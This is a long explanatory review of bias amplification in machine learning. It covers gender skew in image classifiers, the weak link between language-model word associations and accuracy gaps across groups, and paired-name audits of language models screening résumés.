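Accuracy grows with q, so the most accurate policy is to label every unclear photo "woman". The share of all photos labelled "woman" is then 0.58 × 0.88 + 0.12 = 0.63. A classifier that guessed in proportion to the data would label 58% of the unclear photos "woman".

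| Rule for the unclear photos | Labelled "woman" | Accuracy | Men mislabelled | Women mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "woman" | 63% | 95.0% | 504 of 4,200 (12%) | none |
| "Woman" 58% of the time | 58% | 94.2% | 292 of 4,200 (7%) | 292 of 5,800 (5%) |

The second rule reproduces the skew in the data exactly, but it makes about 80 more mistakes, and it makes them on both sexes. A developer who compares the two rules on accuracy alone will pick the first, which makes mistakes only on men.

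In general, the excess equals the share of unclear photos times the minority's share, here 0.12 × 0.42 = 0.05, so it grows as more photos are unclear. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves more broadly that when a classifier's probabilities are accurate, always picking the most likely class skews the totals more as the inputs become less informative, until the classifier puts everyone in the largest group.

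*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for this skew when there are two classes and the inputs are normally distributed. If 75% of cases belong to one class, and the class means differ by half a standard deviation on a single input, the most accurate classifier puts about 99% of cases in the larger class. Any correction of the skew lowers accuracy. The paper measures skew between classes, not groups, but the same formula applies when the classes are "man" and "woman".

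Some amplification is avoidable, however. Leino and colleagues found that models trained by the usual method, gradient descent, give too much weight to weak clues when training data are scarce. If more of these clues point to one class than to the other, the model overpredicts that class, even when the classes are equally common. Removing the clues responsible reduced the skew without hurting accuracy. In a network that labelled celebrity photos as "attractive" or not, this eliminated 95% of the skew.

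Not every classifier favours the likeliest class so strongly. According to *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), if a model samples its answers from accurate probabilities, they have the same class proportions as the data, and under certain conditions ordinary classifiers behave as if they were sampling in this way.

The rule fits the COCO results well. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined Zhao and colleagues' predictions and found that the model had labelled 75.6% of the photos "man", when 71.2% showed men. They moved the threshold until the two shares matched, and the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' earlier, more elaborate remedy adjusts all the predictions together until each object's sex ratio is close to the one in the training data. It reduced the average amplification only to 0.021, though with almost no loss of accuracy.

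The same rule does not fit the extreme cases in imSitu well. For it to raise the share of women in serving from 60% in the training data to 88% in the predictions, 70% of the photos would have to give no clue to the agent's sex. The model's low accuracy may be part of the explanation. It named both the activity and the participants correctly only about 24% of the time, so photos that are clear to people may have been ambiguous to the model. The model also predicted which photos showed serving, and it may have been more likely to predict that activity when the photo showed a woman.

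Following the majority is also accurate only while the majority stays the same. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) compares two networks trained to tell doctors from nurses, a skewed one that saw only male doctors and female nurses and a balanced one that saw equal numbers of men and women in each job. On test photos with the same skew, the skewed network was right 79.3% of the time and the balanced one 77.8%. On balanced test photos, the balanced network stayed at 77.8%, but the skewed one dropped to 69.6% because it recognized only 62.8% of female doctors and 57.0% of male nurses. Each subgroup had only 200 photos, so small differences mean little, but the skewed network's drop is large.

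### Balancing the labels

If a skew in the labels causes amplification, balancing the labels should stop it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this on the same two collections in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. Their models predicted only objects or activities, not gender, so the researchers needed a different measure. They trained one program to guess whether a photo showed a man or a woman from its labels alone, and another to guess it from the model's outputs. They called each program's success rate leakage, with 50% being chance.

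A model's mistakes make gender harder to infer from its predictions, so the team first added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model. Amplification is the model's leakage minus the leakage of these degraded labels. The team then discarded photos until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women.

| | COCO, all photos | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all photos | imSitu, balanced |
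|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photos of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Training photos of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| Leakage from degraded labels | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Leakage from the model | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

Balancing made the labels almost uninformative about gender, but amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled cues in the images. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking photos. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across all the photos, the model will label women as cooking more often than men. Developers can balance the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, but not the unlabelled parts of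 a scene.

Another of the team's experiments supports this explanation. They blacked out a box around every person in the COCO photos and trained a model on what was left. Amplification fell only to 5.29 points, so about half of it remained. The most effective remedy was to penalize the network during training whenever a second network could predict gender from its internal representation. That cut amplification on COCO to 4.57 points, while the F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections, fell from 53.75 to 52.54. The 2017 remedy did not help by this measure, and the amplification of a model that also predicted gender rose slightly with it, from 12.85 points to 13.15.

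The measure probably overstates the effect, because the guessing program was given yes-or-no labels in one case and the model's detailed scores in the other, and scores carry more information. A network could reveal gender through slightly higher scores for "handbag" without ever labelling a handbag that is not there. Leakage therefore shows that a model picked up gender cues, but it does not measure how many of the model's decisions those cues changed.

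### Which way the skew runs

One of the two faults Wang and Russakovsky found in the 2017 measure is that it treats an object as linked to men if more than half of the people pictured with it are men. About 70% of the COCO photos show men, but only 56% of the photos with ovens do. The measure therefore counts ovens as linked to men, even though men appear with them less often than in the photos overall. When the model predicted even fewer men with ovens, the measure showed bias falling by 0.10, although the stereotype had grown stronger.

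Second, the 2017 measure does not distinguish the person's influence on the object label from the object's influence on the gender label. Men's share of the photos with keyboards was 70% in the data and 83% in the predictions. The error was in the gender labels. Among photos that contained a keyboard, the model labelled 78% "man", when the true figure was 70%. Predicting too many keyboards in photos of men could also have raised men's share, but the model predicted too few, finding keyboards in 0.20% of those photos when 0.32% contained one.

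Their replacement therefore has two versions, one for each direction. For the influence of the group on the task, the change for each pair of group and task is

Δ = (share of the group that the model labels with the task) − (share of the group that really has it)

If the group and the task go together in the data more often than chance would produce, Δ counts as it is. Otherwise its sign is reversed, so a positive number always means a stronger link than in the data. The measure is the average over all pairs. For example, suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in a set of photos are painting, and a model labels 36 of the women and 6 of the men as painting. The women's rate rises from 0.75 to 0.90, which counts as 0.15. The men's rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15, which counts as 0.10 because the sign is reversed, and the average is 0.125. The other version looks at photos with a given task and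 compares the share of people the model assigns to a group with the real share.

In one experiment, the researchers hid people in the COCO photos behind masks. By the 2017 measure, this increased amplification from 0.010 to 0.019. The new measure, which separates the two directions, shows that the influence of gender on object labels fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051, making the predictions slightly less skewed than the data. The influence of objects on gender labels rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had to guess the person's sex from the scene. Wang and Russakovsky suggest avoiding this second kind of amplification by not predicting gender at all, for instance by writing "person" in image captions.

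They also warn that a score of zero does not prove a model is fair. The risk score COMPAS showed almost no amplification at nearly any threshold because it matched the arrest records, but its false positive rates differed widely between racial groups. *DPA* (2024) also points out that the directional measure is always zero on a balanced dataset, however skewed the predictions are, so it could not have detected what Wang and colleagues found with leakage.

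### What makes amplification grow or shrink

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, replaced gender with an artificial group that they could control. They took small photos of clothes, animals and objects and split the categories at random into a positive and a negative class. They then reversed the brightness of some photos, which formed one group, while the rest formed the other. At one setting, they reversed 20% of the positive class and 80% of the negative class, so the group predicted the class well but not perfectly. They trained 20 or more networks at each setting and used the directional measure.

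Amplification was zero by definition when the group and the class were unrelated. On the clothing photos, it was also zero when the group completely determined the class, because the link could not get any stronger. Between these extremes, the networks consistently exaggerated the link, generally by more when the data were more skewed.

Small networks amplified strongly, probably because they relied on the reversed brightness, which is easier to detect than the object. Amplification fell as networks grew and then rose again, perhaps because large networks could learn both signals, and the group signal made their predictions more confident. Amplification also fell and then rose with increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. The value that minimized amplification was nearly three times the value that maximized accuracy, so a developer may have to give up some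 accuracy to minimize amplification. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Amplification was also lower with very small training sets, apparently because the networks did not learn the link.

Networks amplified the skew in their training data most strongly early in training, when they were very accurate on photos that fitted the pattern and very inaccurate on the others. To find out why, Hall and colleagues swapped the task and the group, so that the network had to detect reversed brightness and the kind of object defined the group. Early in training, these networks' predictions were less skewed than their data. In both cases, the networks first learned whichever signal was simpler. Bell and Sagun later linked this tendency to gaps in accuracy.

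In a last experiment, Hall and colleagues blended pairs of photos, with one photo determining the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group was hard to see, the networks' predictions linked class and group less strongly than the training data did. Once the group photo was more visible than the class photo, the predictions linked them more strongly than the training data did, and increasingly so as the difference in visibility grew. A person's sex is often easier to recognize than what the person is doing, which may explain why photos of people are prone to amplification. The researchers tested only two classes and two artificial groups, and caution that their results may not carry over to other settings.

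*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes a similar pattern in software that scores students' written answers. It measures amplification by taking the gap in high scores between English learners and other students in the predictions and subtracting the same gap in the labels. The training data contain few high-scoring answers by English learners, so a model may treat the phrasing of high-scoring native speakers as a sign of a good answer and widen the gap.

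### Models less skewed than their data

Researchers long had to guess how skewed the data were for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in one such collection. They computed women's share of the photos whose captions contained each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor". They then asked two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, for 100 pictures of each kind of person.

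The share of women in the data predicted 63% to 64% of the variation between words in the generated pictures. For CLIP, a network that matches images with text, the figure was 57% to 71%, depending on the test photos. These figures measure how well the data predict which words are skewed towards women, but not whether a model is more skewed than its data, because a model that doubled every skew would fit the line just as well. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the rest of the variation to amplification or to more complicated patterns in the data.

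The settings people use to run an image generator can affect the skew in its pictures as much as its training does. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) left trained generators unchanged and varied the sampling settings, which control how the program turns random noise into a picture. Some settings made the pictures more skewed than the training data, and others made them less skewed.

*Stay Fair!* (2026) examines a setting called guidance. The generator makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one without it, and guidance pushes the picture away from the prediction made without the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, guidance made the majority sex more dominant in 75.0% of cases for mostly male occupations and 70.8% for mostly female ones. The researchers think the difference arises because the prediction without a prompt leans female, so moving away from it favours men. When they shifted that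 prediction towards men, the difference in amplification between the two kinds of occupation fell from 3.8 points to 0.3.

The worked example assumed that a classifier picks the likelier sex when an image gives no clue. Four recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often did the opposite. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed the models pictures of faceless or hidden figures at work, 60 for each of 15 occupations, and asked them to guess "male" or "female". The table compares the answers with women's share of the US workforce.

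| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Pictures labelled "female", lowest and highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7% | 12% to 42% |
| Chef | 26% | 0% |
| Florist | 66% | 12% to 18% |
| Nurse | 87% | 42% to 67% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 3% to 12% |

The models exaggerated the male majority among chefs, understated it among pilots, and reversed the female majority among florists and hairdressers. A general preference for "male" explains this better than amplification of each occupation's ratio. The experiment compared the models' labels with the workforce, not with the training data, so it cannot show where the preference came from. One possible source is the imbalance in the web images that Girrbach and colleagues labelled, where 42% of the people are men and 35% are women.

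When the researchers asked the models only to describe what the person was doing, three of the four almost never mentioned gender. Most of the skew therefore appeared only when the models had to guess the person's gender. The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of the pictures with lists of male and female words. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the representations were closer to the female words even though the answer was "male". This association with female words was strongest in the middle layers of the networks and weakened towards the output.

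## Language models: word associations and accuracy across groups

The vision-language models sometimes linked a pictured worker more closely to female words and still answered "male". A similar question is whether a text classifier makes more mistakes for one sex than for the other when it is built on a language model that links "nurse" with women and "surgeon" with men.

A classifier built on a language model has two training sets. The first is the pretraining text, billions of words from websites, books and encyclopedias, from which the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words. The second is labelled task data, such as comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless, which developers use to adjust the pretrained model to their task (fine-tuning). Either set can be skewed against a group, but most developers control only the second. Many now skip fine-tuning and describe the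 task in a prompt instead.

### Text about a group and text by its members

Association bias is a systematic difference in how a model encodes words that refer to different groups. The usual test for it is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings point in similar directions. For a word such as "engineer", the test takes the average similarity to a list of male words and subtracts the average similarity to a list of female words. It averages these differences over a set of career words and over a set of family words, subtracts one average from the other, and divides by the standard deviation of the differences across both sets. A score of zero means that the career words and the family words have the same average difference.

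Accuracy can differ between groups both on text about them and on text written by their members. For example, a comment filter might wrongly flag harmless remarks that mention gay people, or misread comments written in a regional dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) makes the same distinction when it tests associations, naming a dialect in some prompts and using it in others.

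Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that researchers often treat association bias as the same thing as unequal accuracy across groups of users, or as its cause. They set out to show that either can exist without the other.

### Four regions and seven words

In their thought experiment, people from four regions write messages using only seven words. One word is positive, one neutral and one negative. The other four are "northern", "eastern", "western" and "southern", which people use only to insult another region. Northerners insult the east, easterners the west, westerners the south, and southerners the north. Each person uses the three general words and their one insult equally often.

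A simple classifier trained on these messages learns that all four regional words are negative. That is an association bias against every region, yet the classifier labels everyone's messages correctly. Now suppose that a developer removes the bias against the north by making "northern" equally likely in positive, negative and neutral messages. If each message is a single word, and the classifier guesses at random among the three labels when it sees "northern", the accuracies are:

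| Writers | Insult they use | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners | "eastern" | 100% | 100% |
| Easterners | "western" | 100% | 100% |
| Westerners | "southern" | 100% | 100% |
| Southerners | "northern" | 100% | 83% |

The change hurts southerners, who use the word, without helping northerners, who never use it. The size of the loss depends on how the classifier guesses. Half of all messages are negative, so a classifier that fell back on the most common label would still get "northern" right.

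Removing the bias could help northerners if they used the word themselves, but differently. Suppose they wrote "northern" with pride in a quarter of their messages, but the classifier still learned it as an insult because southerners were far more numerous. It would get 75% of northerners' messages right, and guessing at random on messages containing "northern" would raise that to 83%. Cabello and colleagues call this condition the In-Group Affinity Assumption, meaning that members of a group use the words for their own group more often than outsiders do, or in different ways.

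They think the assumption is mostly false, and cite studies in which people write more about others than about themselves. Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did, and the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. They make an exception for slurs that a group has reclaimed, which its members use in a different sense. These examples don't show how often the assumption holds. It may well hold for a toxicity filter, since gay people who mention being gay in a comment use a word that the filter may have learned to treat as a sign of toxicity.

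Cabello and colleagues also question one of the four origins of bias that Shah and colleagues listed, semantic bias in embeddings, and point out that a gap between groups can arise without any of the four. For example, people with dyslexia vary more in their spelling, so a model may serve them worse even if its training data represents them fairly.

### Thirteen real models

To test the link in practice, the team used 13 pretrained BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words and were widely used around 2020. They measured association bias in three ways, each with the same 60 occupations, half of them stereotypically female. For the sentence "___ is a chef", one measure compares the probability of "he" with its probability when "chef" is hidden too, and does the same for "she". If "he" rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and "she" falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the score is ln(0.6/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.3)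 = 0.59, so the model links chefs with men. The other two measures are versions of WEAT.

To measure accuracy, they used sentences in which people had filled in a missing word, such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___". A model does well for a group if it predicts the words that the group's members chose. They recorded how often the model's top guess matched, and a ranking score that gives 1 for a match on the first guess, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. They calculated the difference between the model's scores for men and for women on each measure.

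The measures of association bias disagreed on its direction. Nine of the 13 models leaned towards women by word probabilities, but all 13 leaned towards men by both versions of WEAT. Cabello and colleagues conclude that association bias and accuracy gaps are uncorrelated. They report only the sign of each correlation, but the values can be calculated from their published scores. The table uses only the size of the word-probability score, not its direction.

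| Association measure | Correlation with gap in top guesses | Correlation with gap in ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| WEAT, averaged over the early layers | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| WEAT, words placed in a sentence | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Five of the six correlations are close to zero. The sixth, 0.61, would support a link, but with six comparisons among 13 models, there is roughly a one in seven probability that at least one would be this strong by chance. The near-zero correlations are also weak evidence against a link, because the accuracy gaps were at most 1.6 percentage points, leaving little for association bias to explain, and 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

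### Embedding scores and task scores

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues ran an earlier and larger test on text about groups in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They used word2vec and fastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed embedding. They deliberately made the embeddings more or less biased, either by deleting some stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart afterwards. For each version, they computed WEAT scores, trained a system on the embeddings and measured the system's gaps between groups in true positive rate and positive predictive value.

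One system did coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may wrongly link "she" to the nurse. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and for them the gap was between tweets aimed at different groups, such as women and men.

Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between word associations and accuracy gaps held for every task and language. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec, which disappeared with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the true positive gap rose with the WEAT score in models whose word vectors had been moved and fell with it in models whose training text had been changed. Even before these changes, the choice of embedding could reverse the accuracy gap. With fastText, the positive predictive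 value was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, and with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Part of the disagreement came from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists taken from the task's test data, so that both scores concerned the same words. It found moderate to high correlations for coreference but little or none for hate speech. Even where the two scores correlated, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had a coreference gap of about 0.1 in F1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the choice of data mattered. An association measure correlated strongly with task bias when both came from the same dataset, but there was almost no correlation when the association measure came from another one (r² = 0.025).

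### Which training set matters more

Neither test separates the effect of the pretraining text from that of the task data. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, using RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, on two tasks. In one, the classifier predicted a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. In the other, it flagged toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and the team looked at harmless comments containing any of 50 words for groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

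Bias at first appeared to carry over from the pretrained model. Occupations that RoBERTa linked with men before fine-tuning tended to have lower true positive rates for women afterwards (a correlation of 0.43). Groups that RoBERTa described more negatively tended to have more false alarms (0.59).

The team then added random noise to the pretrained model's embeddings, removed its gender associations with a standard method, or skipped pretraining altogether. The associations changed a great deal, but the gaps in the finished classifiers mostly stayed. However strongly the team removed the associations, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. A version without pretraining had almost the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the pretrained one (a correlation of 0.93), but was less accurate overall (80.4% against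 86.3%).

In a regression across all these versions, the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's was more closely related to the task data than to the pretrained model. The ratio was 6.5% higher when the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher. It changed by only 0.5% with a large cut in the pretrained model's association, as big as the one the removal method achieved for nurses. In the toxicity task, the pretrained model mattered more, but still less than the task data. False alarms were 6.3% more common when training comments containing a word were toxic 10% more often, and 3.7% more common with a large increase in the pretrained model's negativity.

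When Steed and colleagues balanced the task data by evening out the pronouns in each occupation, the gaps hardly changed. They think the share of "she" biographies is only a proxy for subtler differences in how people write about men and women, which remain after balancing. Balanced photo collections failed to stop amplification for a similar reason. In the toxicity task, deleting every comment that mentioned a group removed the bias only if the model had no pretraining. The pretrained model still flagged the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because the word appeared so often as an insult in its web training text.

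Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the bias comes from the pretrained model. They trained 63 classifiers from seven pretrained models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Then they made an all-male and an all-female version of each test review by swapping words such as "he" and "actress", and compared the scores. The difference was highly significant in 57 classifiers, favouring the male version in 41 and the female version in 16. Removing or balancing gendered words in the training reviews had no considerable effect on the bias, but the size and design of the pretrained model were related to it.

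The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions. In both, simple edits to the task data failed to remove a pretrained model's bias. Jentzsch and Turan measured behaviour bias, comparing scores without reference to true labels, whereas Steed and colleagues compared error rates. A gendered word can shift every score slightly without pushing many reviews across the threshold.

### From pretraining text to what a model writes

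The strongest evidence that skewed text produces a skewed model comes from models whose pretraining text is public. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied OLMo 7B, an openly published model, and Dolma, the text it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, the team took 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The team then had OLMo and two versions with further training continue neutral, positive and negative sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", and counted gendered words in more than three million of the resulting texts.

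Their main measure is the average distance of occupations from an even split between men and women. A value of 0.25 corresponds to a split of 75 to 25.

| | Average distance from an even split | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 0.25 | towards men |
| Base model | 0.35 | towards men |
| After training on example answers | 0.21 | mixed |
| After further training on people's preferences | 0.25 | towards women |

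The base model followed the pretraining text closely across occupations but exaggerated the text's male lean, a case of bias amplification. The last model had the same score as the pretraining text, but mostly because it wrote about women too often. In healthcare support jobs, where the pretraining text was almost evenly split, the last model's distance from an even split was 0.37. It still linked women less with manual work than with other jobs, so the stereotype remained even though the overall lean had reversed.

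This is a correlation between text and output, and both could reflect the same wider culture. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested for cause and effect in *Rewriting History*. They started from a saved, partly trained version of a model, found the next documents in its training text that mention certain professions, swapped the pronouns in them, and repeated that stretch of training. They compared the retrained model with the original on a coreference test. They found that how often words appear together does not fully explain a model's biases.

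The effects of later training stages are even harder to explain from the data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the newer OLMo 3 at four stages of training. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' sex. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. If half of the base model's workers had been women, the share after the last stage would be 76%.

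Thaler and colleagues had suggested that fairly balanced example answers might explain the shift towards women. In OLMo 3's example answers, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain such a large change, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. The older base model underrepresented women, while the newer one overrepresented them relative to US labour statistics in nearly all of the 84 occupations the team first checked. Heavily male occupations stayed mostly male throughout.

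### Associations and answers in newer models

The models in the earlier tests learned by filling in hidden words, and developers fine-tuned them. Recent models predict the next word, and people mostly use them through prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies found no transfer because they looked only at the older models or used a different measure at each stage. The researchers used the same measure at both stages, the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. They calculated it from the model's next-word predictions and again from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt.

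Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral. This is strong evidence that prompting leaves a model's occupational leanings in place. But both scores come from the same sentences and the same unchanged model, so they are much more likely to correlate highly than scores from a word-association test and a separate task. Sivakumar and colleagues also make no claim about cause.

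In half of the test sentences the pronoun could refer to either occupation, and in the other half the grammar settles it. Llama 3 8B, prompted without examples, showed an average bias of 49% on the ambiguous sentences and 7% on the clear ones. Its associations mattered most when the sentence did not supply the answer, but they also reduced accuracy on clear sentences. The model was right on 98% of those that fitted the stereotype and 91% of those that did not. Adding a statement that most people in an occupation belong to the unexpected sex cut the average bias from 28% to 9% and reversed its direction in many occupations, but a similar statement about "all" people in an occupation barely changed Falcon's bias.

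Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite and some common, to test whether associations affect decisions when models have other evidence. For each surname, eight recent models distributed 100 points across levels of university prestige and types of school. The models also scored applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the name.

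| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Extra decision score for elite surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.146 |

Gemini had the strongest association of the eight models and almost no difference in decisions. Llama had one of the weakest associations but was the only model with a statistically detectable advantage for elite names, a small one of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Across all eight, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but in five of them the difference in decisions was small enough to pass a test of practical equivalence that Abdullah X had set in advance. The files contained clear evidence about each applicant, so the result may not extend to decisions based on less clear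 evidence.

A model can retain an association even when its decisions are equal across groups. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined the pattern of internal activity that represents the user's competence in several openly available models. A user's gender, race and social class shifted this pattern even where tests of the models' answers found no gap. Changing the pattern directly changed the models' behaviour in a question-answering task and a hiring task. An association that has no effect in one test could therefore still affect decisions in another.

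### How far the disagreement is one of measurement

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once the comparisons are laid side by side.

| Study | What it compared | Units compared | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabello and colleagues | Associations and accuracy for men and women as writers | 13 models | None reliable |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Associations and accuracy on text about groups | Altered versions of two embeddings | Only in some settings |
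| Steed and colleagues | Associations and accuracy on text about groups | Occupations or groups | Moderate, mostly explained by task data |
| Thaler and colleagues | Pretraining text and generated text | 220 occupations | Strong in the base model |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | One bias measure before and after prompting | 40 occupations | Very strong |
| Abdullah X | Associations and decisions | 8 models | None reliable |

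The strong links are between two measures of association, taken either from training text and output or from the same model under two conditions, while the links between an association and something else, such as accuracy or a decision, are weak. The findings of Thaler and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Cabello and colleagues, because a skew in the pretraining text can give a model a stereotype without making it less accurate for the people the stereotype concerns.

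The result also depends on whether the correlation is computed across occupations or across models. A correlation across occupations tests whether a model makes more mistakes about women in the jobs it links with men, while one across models tests whether more stereotyped models have larger gaps. The first can be true without the second, for instance if every model has the same stereotypes and the size of each model's gap depends on its task data.

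The 2020 experiments found a moderate link between WEAT scores and accuracy gaps across groups with word2vec but none with fastText, even with the same WEAT test and the same task, so differences in measurement can't fully explain the results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that fastText behaves less predictably because it builds words from shared fragments, so changing one word affects others. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier is less accurate for dialect speakers has to test it on text that dialect speakers wrote.

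## Résumé screening by language models

People who audit hiring software usually test its decisions directly, because a model's word associations are a poor guide to them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software almost all of the largest US companies use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

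### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers submit the same résumé under different names, for example one typical of White Americans and one typical of Black Americans, and compare the decisions. Only the name differs, so a systematic difference in the decisions is a behaviour bias. Economists first used the test on human employers, answering real job adverts with invented applications. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in callback rates.

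Gao and colleagues ran the test on 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs, they wrote four pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, and prompted every model to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, answered "yes" for only the White name in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and for only the Black name in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

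The gap can be much smaller than the share of decisions that depend on the name. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of those changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so the gap was 3.01 percentage points. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with race, since a model can react to any difference between two names.

The test needs no true labels, so it doesn't measure accuracy, and a model that rejects everyone passes it. Because both copies of a résumé have the same qualifications, the selection-rate identity implies that any gap in selection rates comes from unequal true or false positive rates. Without true labels, the test can't show whether the model is rejecting suitable people from one group or accepting unsuitable people from the other.

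### Audits that disagree

The table shows five of the models Gao and colleagues tested. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
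| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model of the 14 that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, though two of those margins were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias has reversed between generations of models, but their data include only one model from the older generation.

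Another audit found the opposite bias in GPT-3.5. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and colleges to signal race and sex, then asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The differences were at most about 0.2 standard deviations, and those for GPT-3.5 were about average. The two audits differed in the type of job, the form of the answer and possibly the version of GPT-3.5, so it is unclear which of these reversed the result.

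The strongest result in favour of White names comes from embedding models, which convert text into numerical representations that can be compared. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three of these models. They added names to 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% most similar to each job. White names were significantly over-represented in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names were significantly over-represented in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. Every comparison of Black men with White men favoured White men. These percentages show how often the differences were significant, not how large they were.

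Much of the racial result depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of web text, to mirror the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

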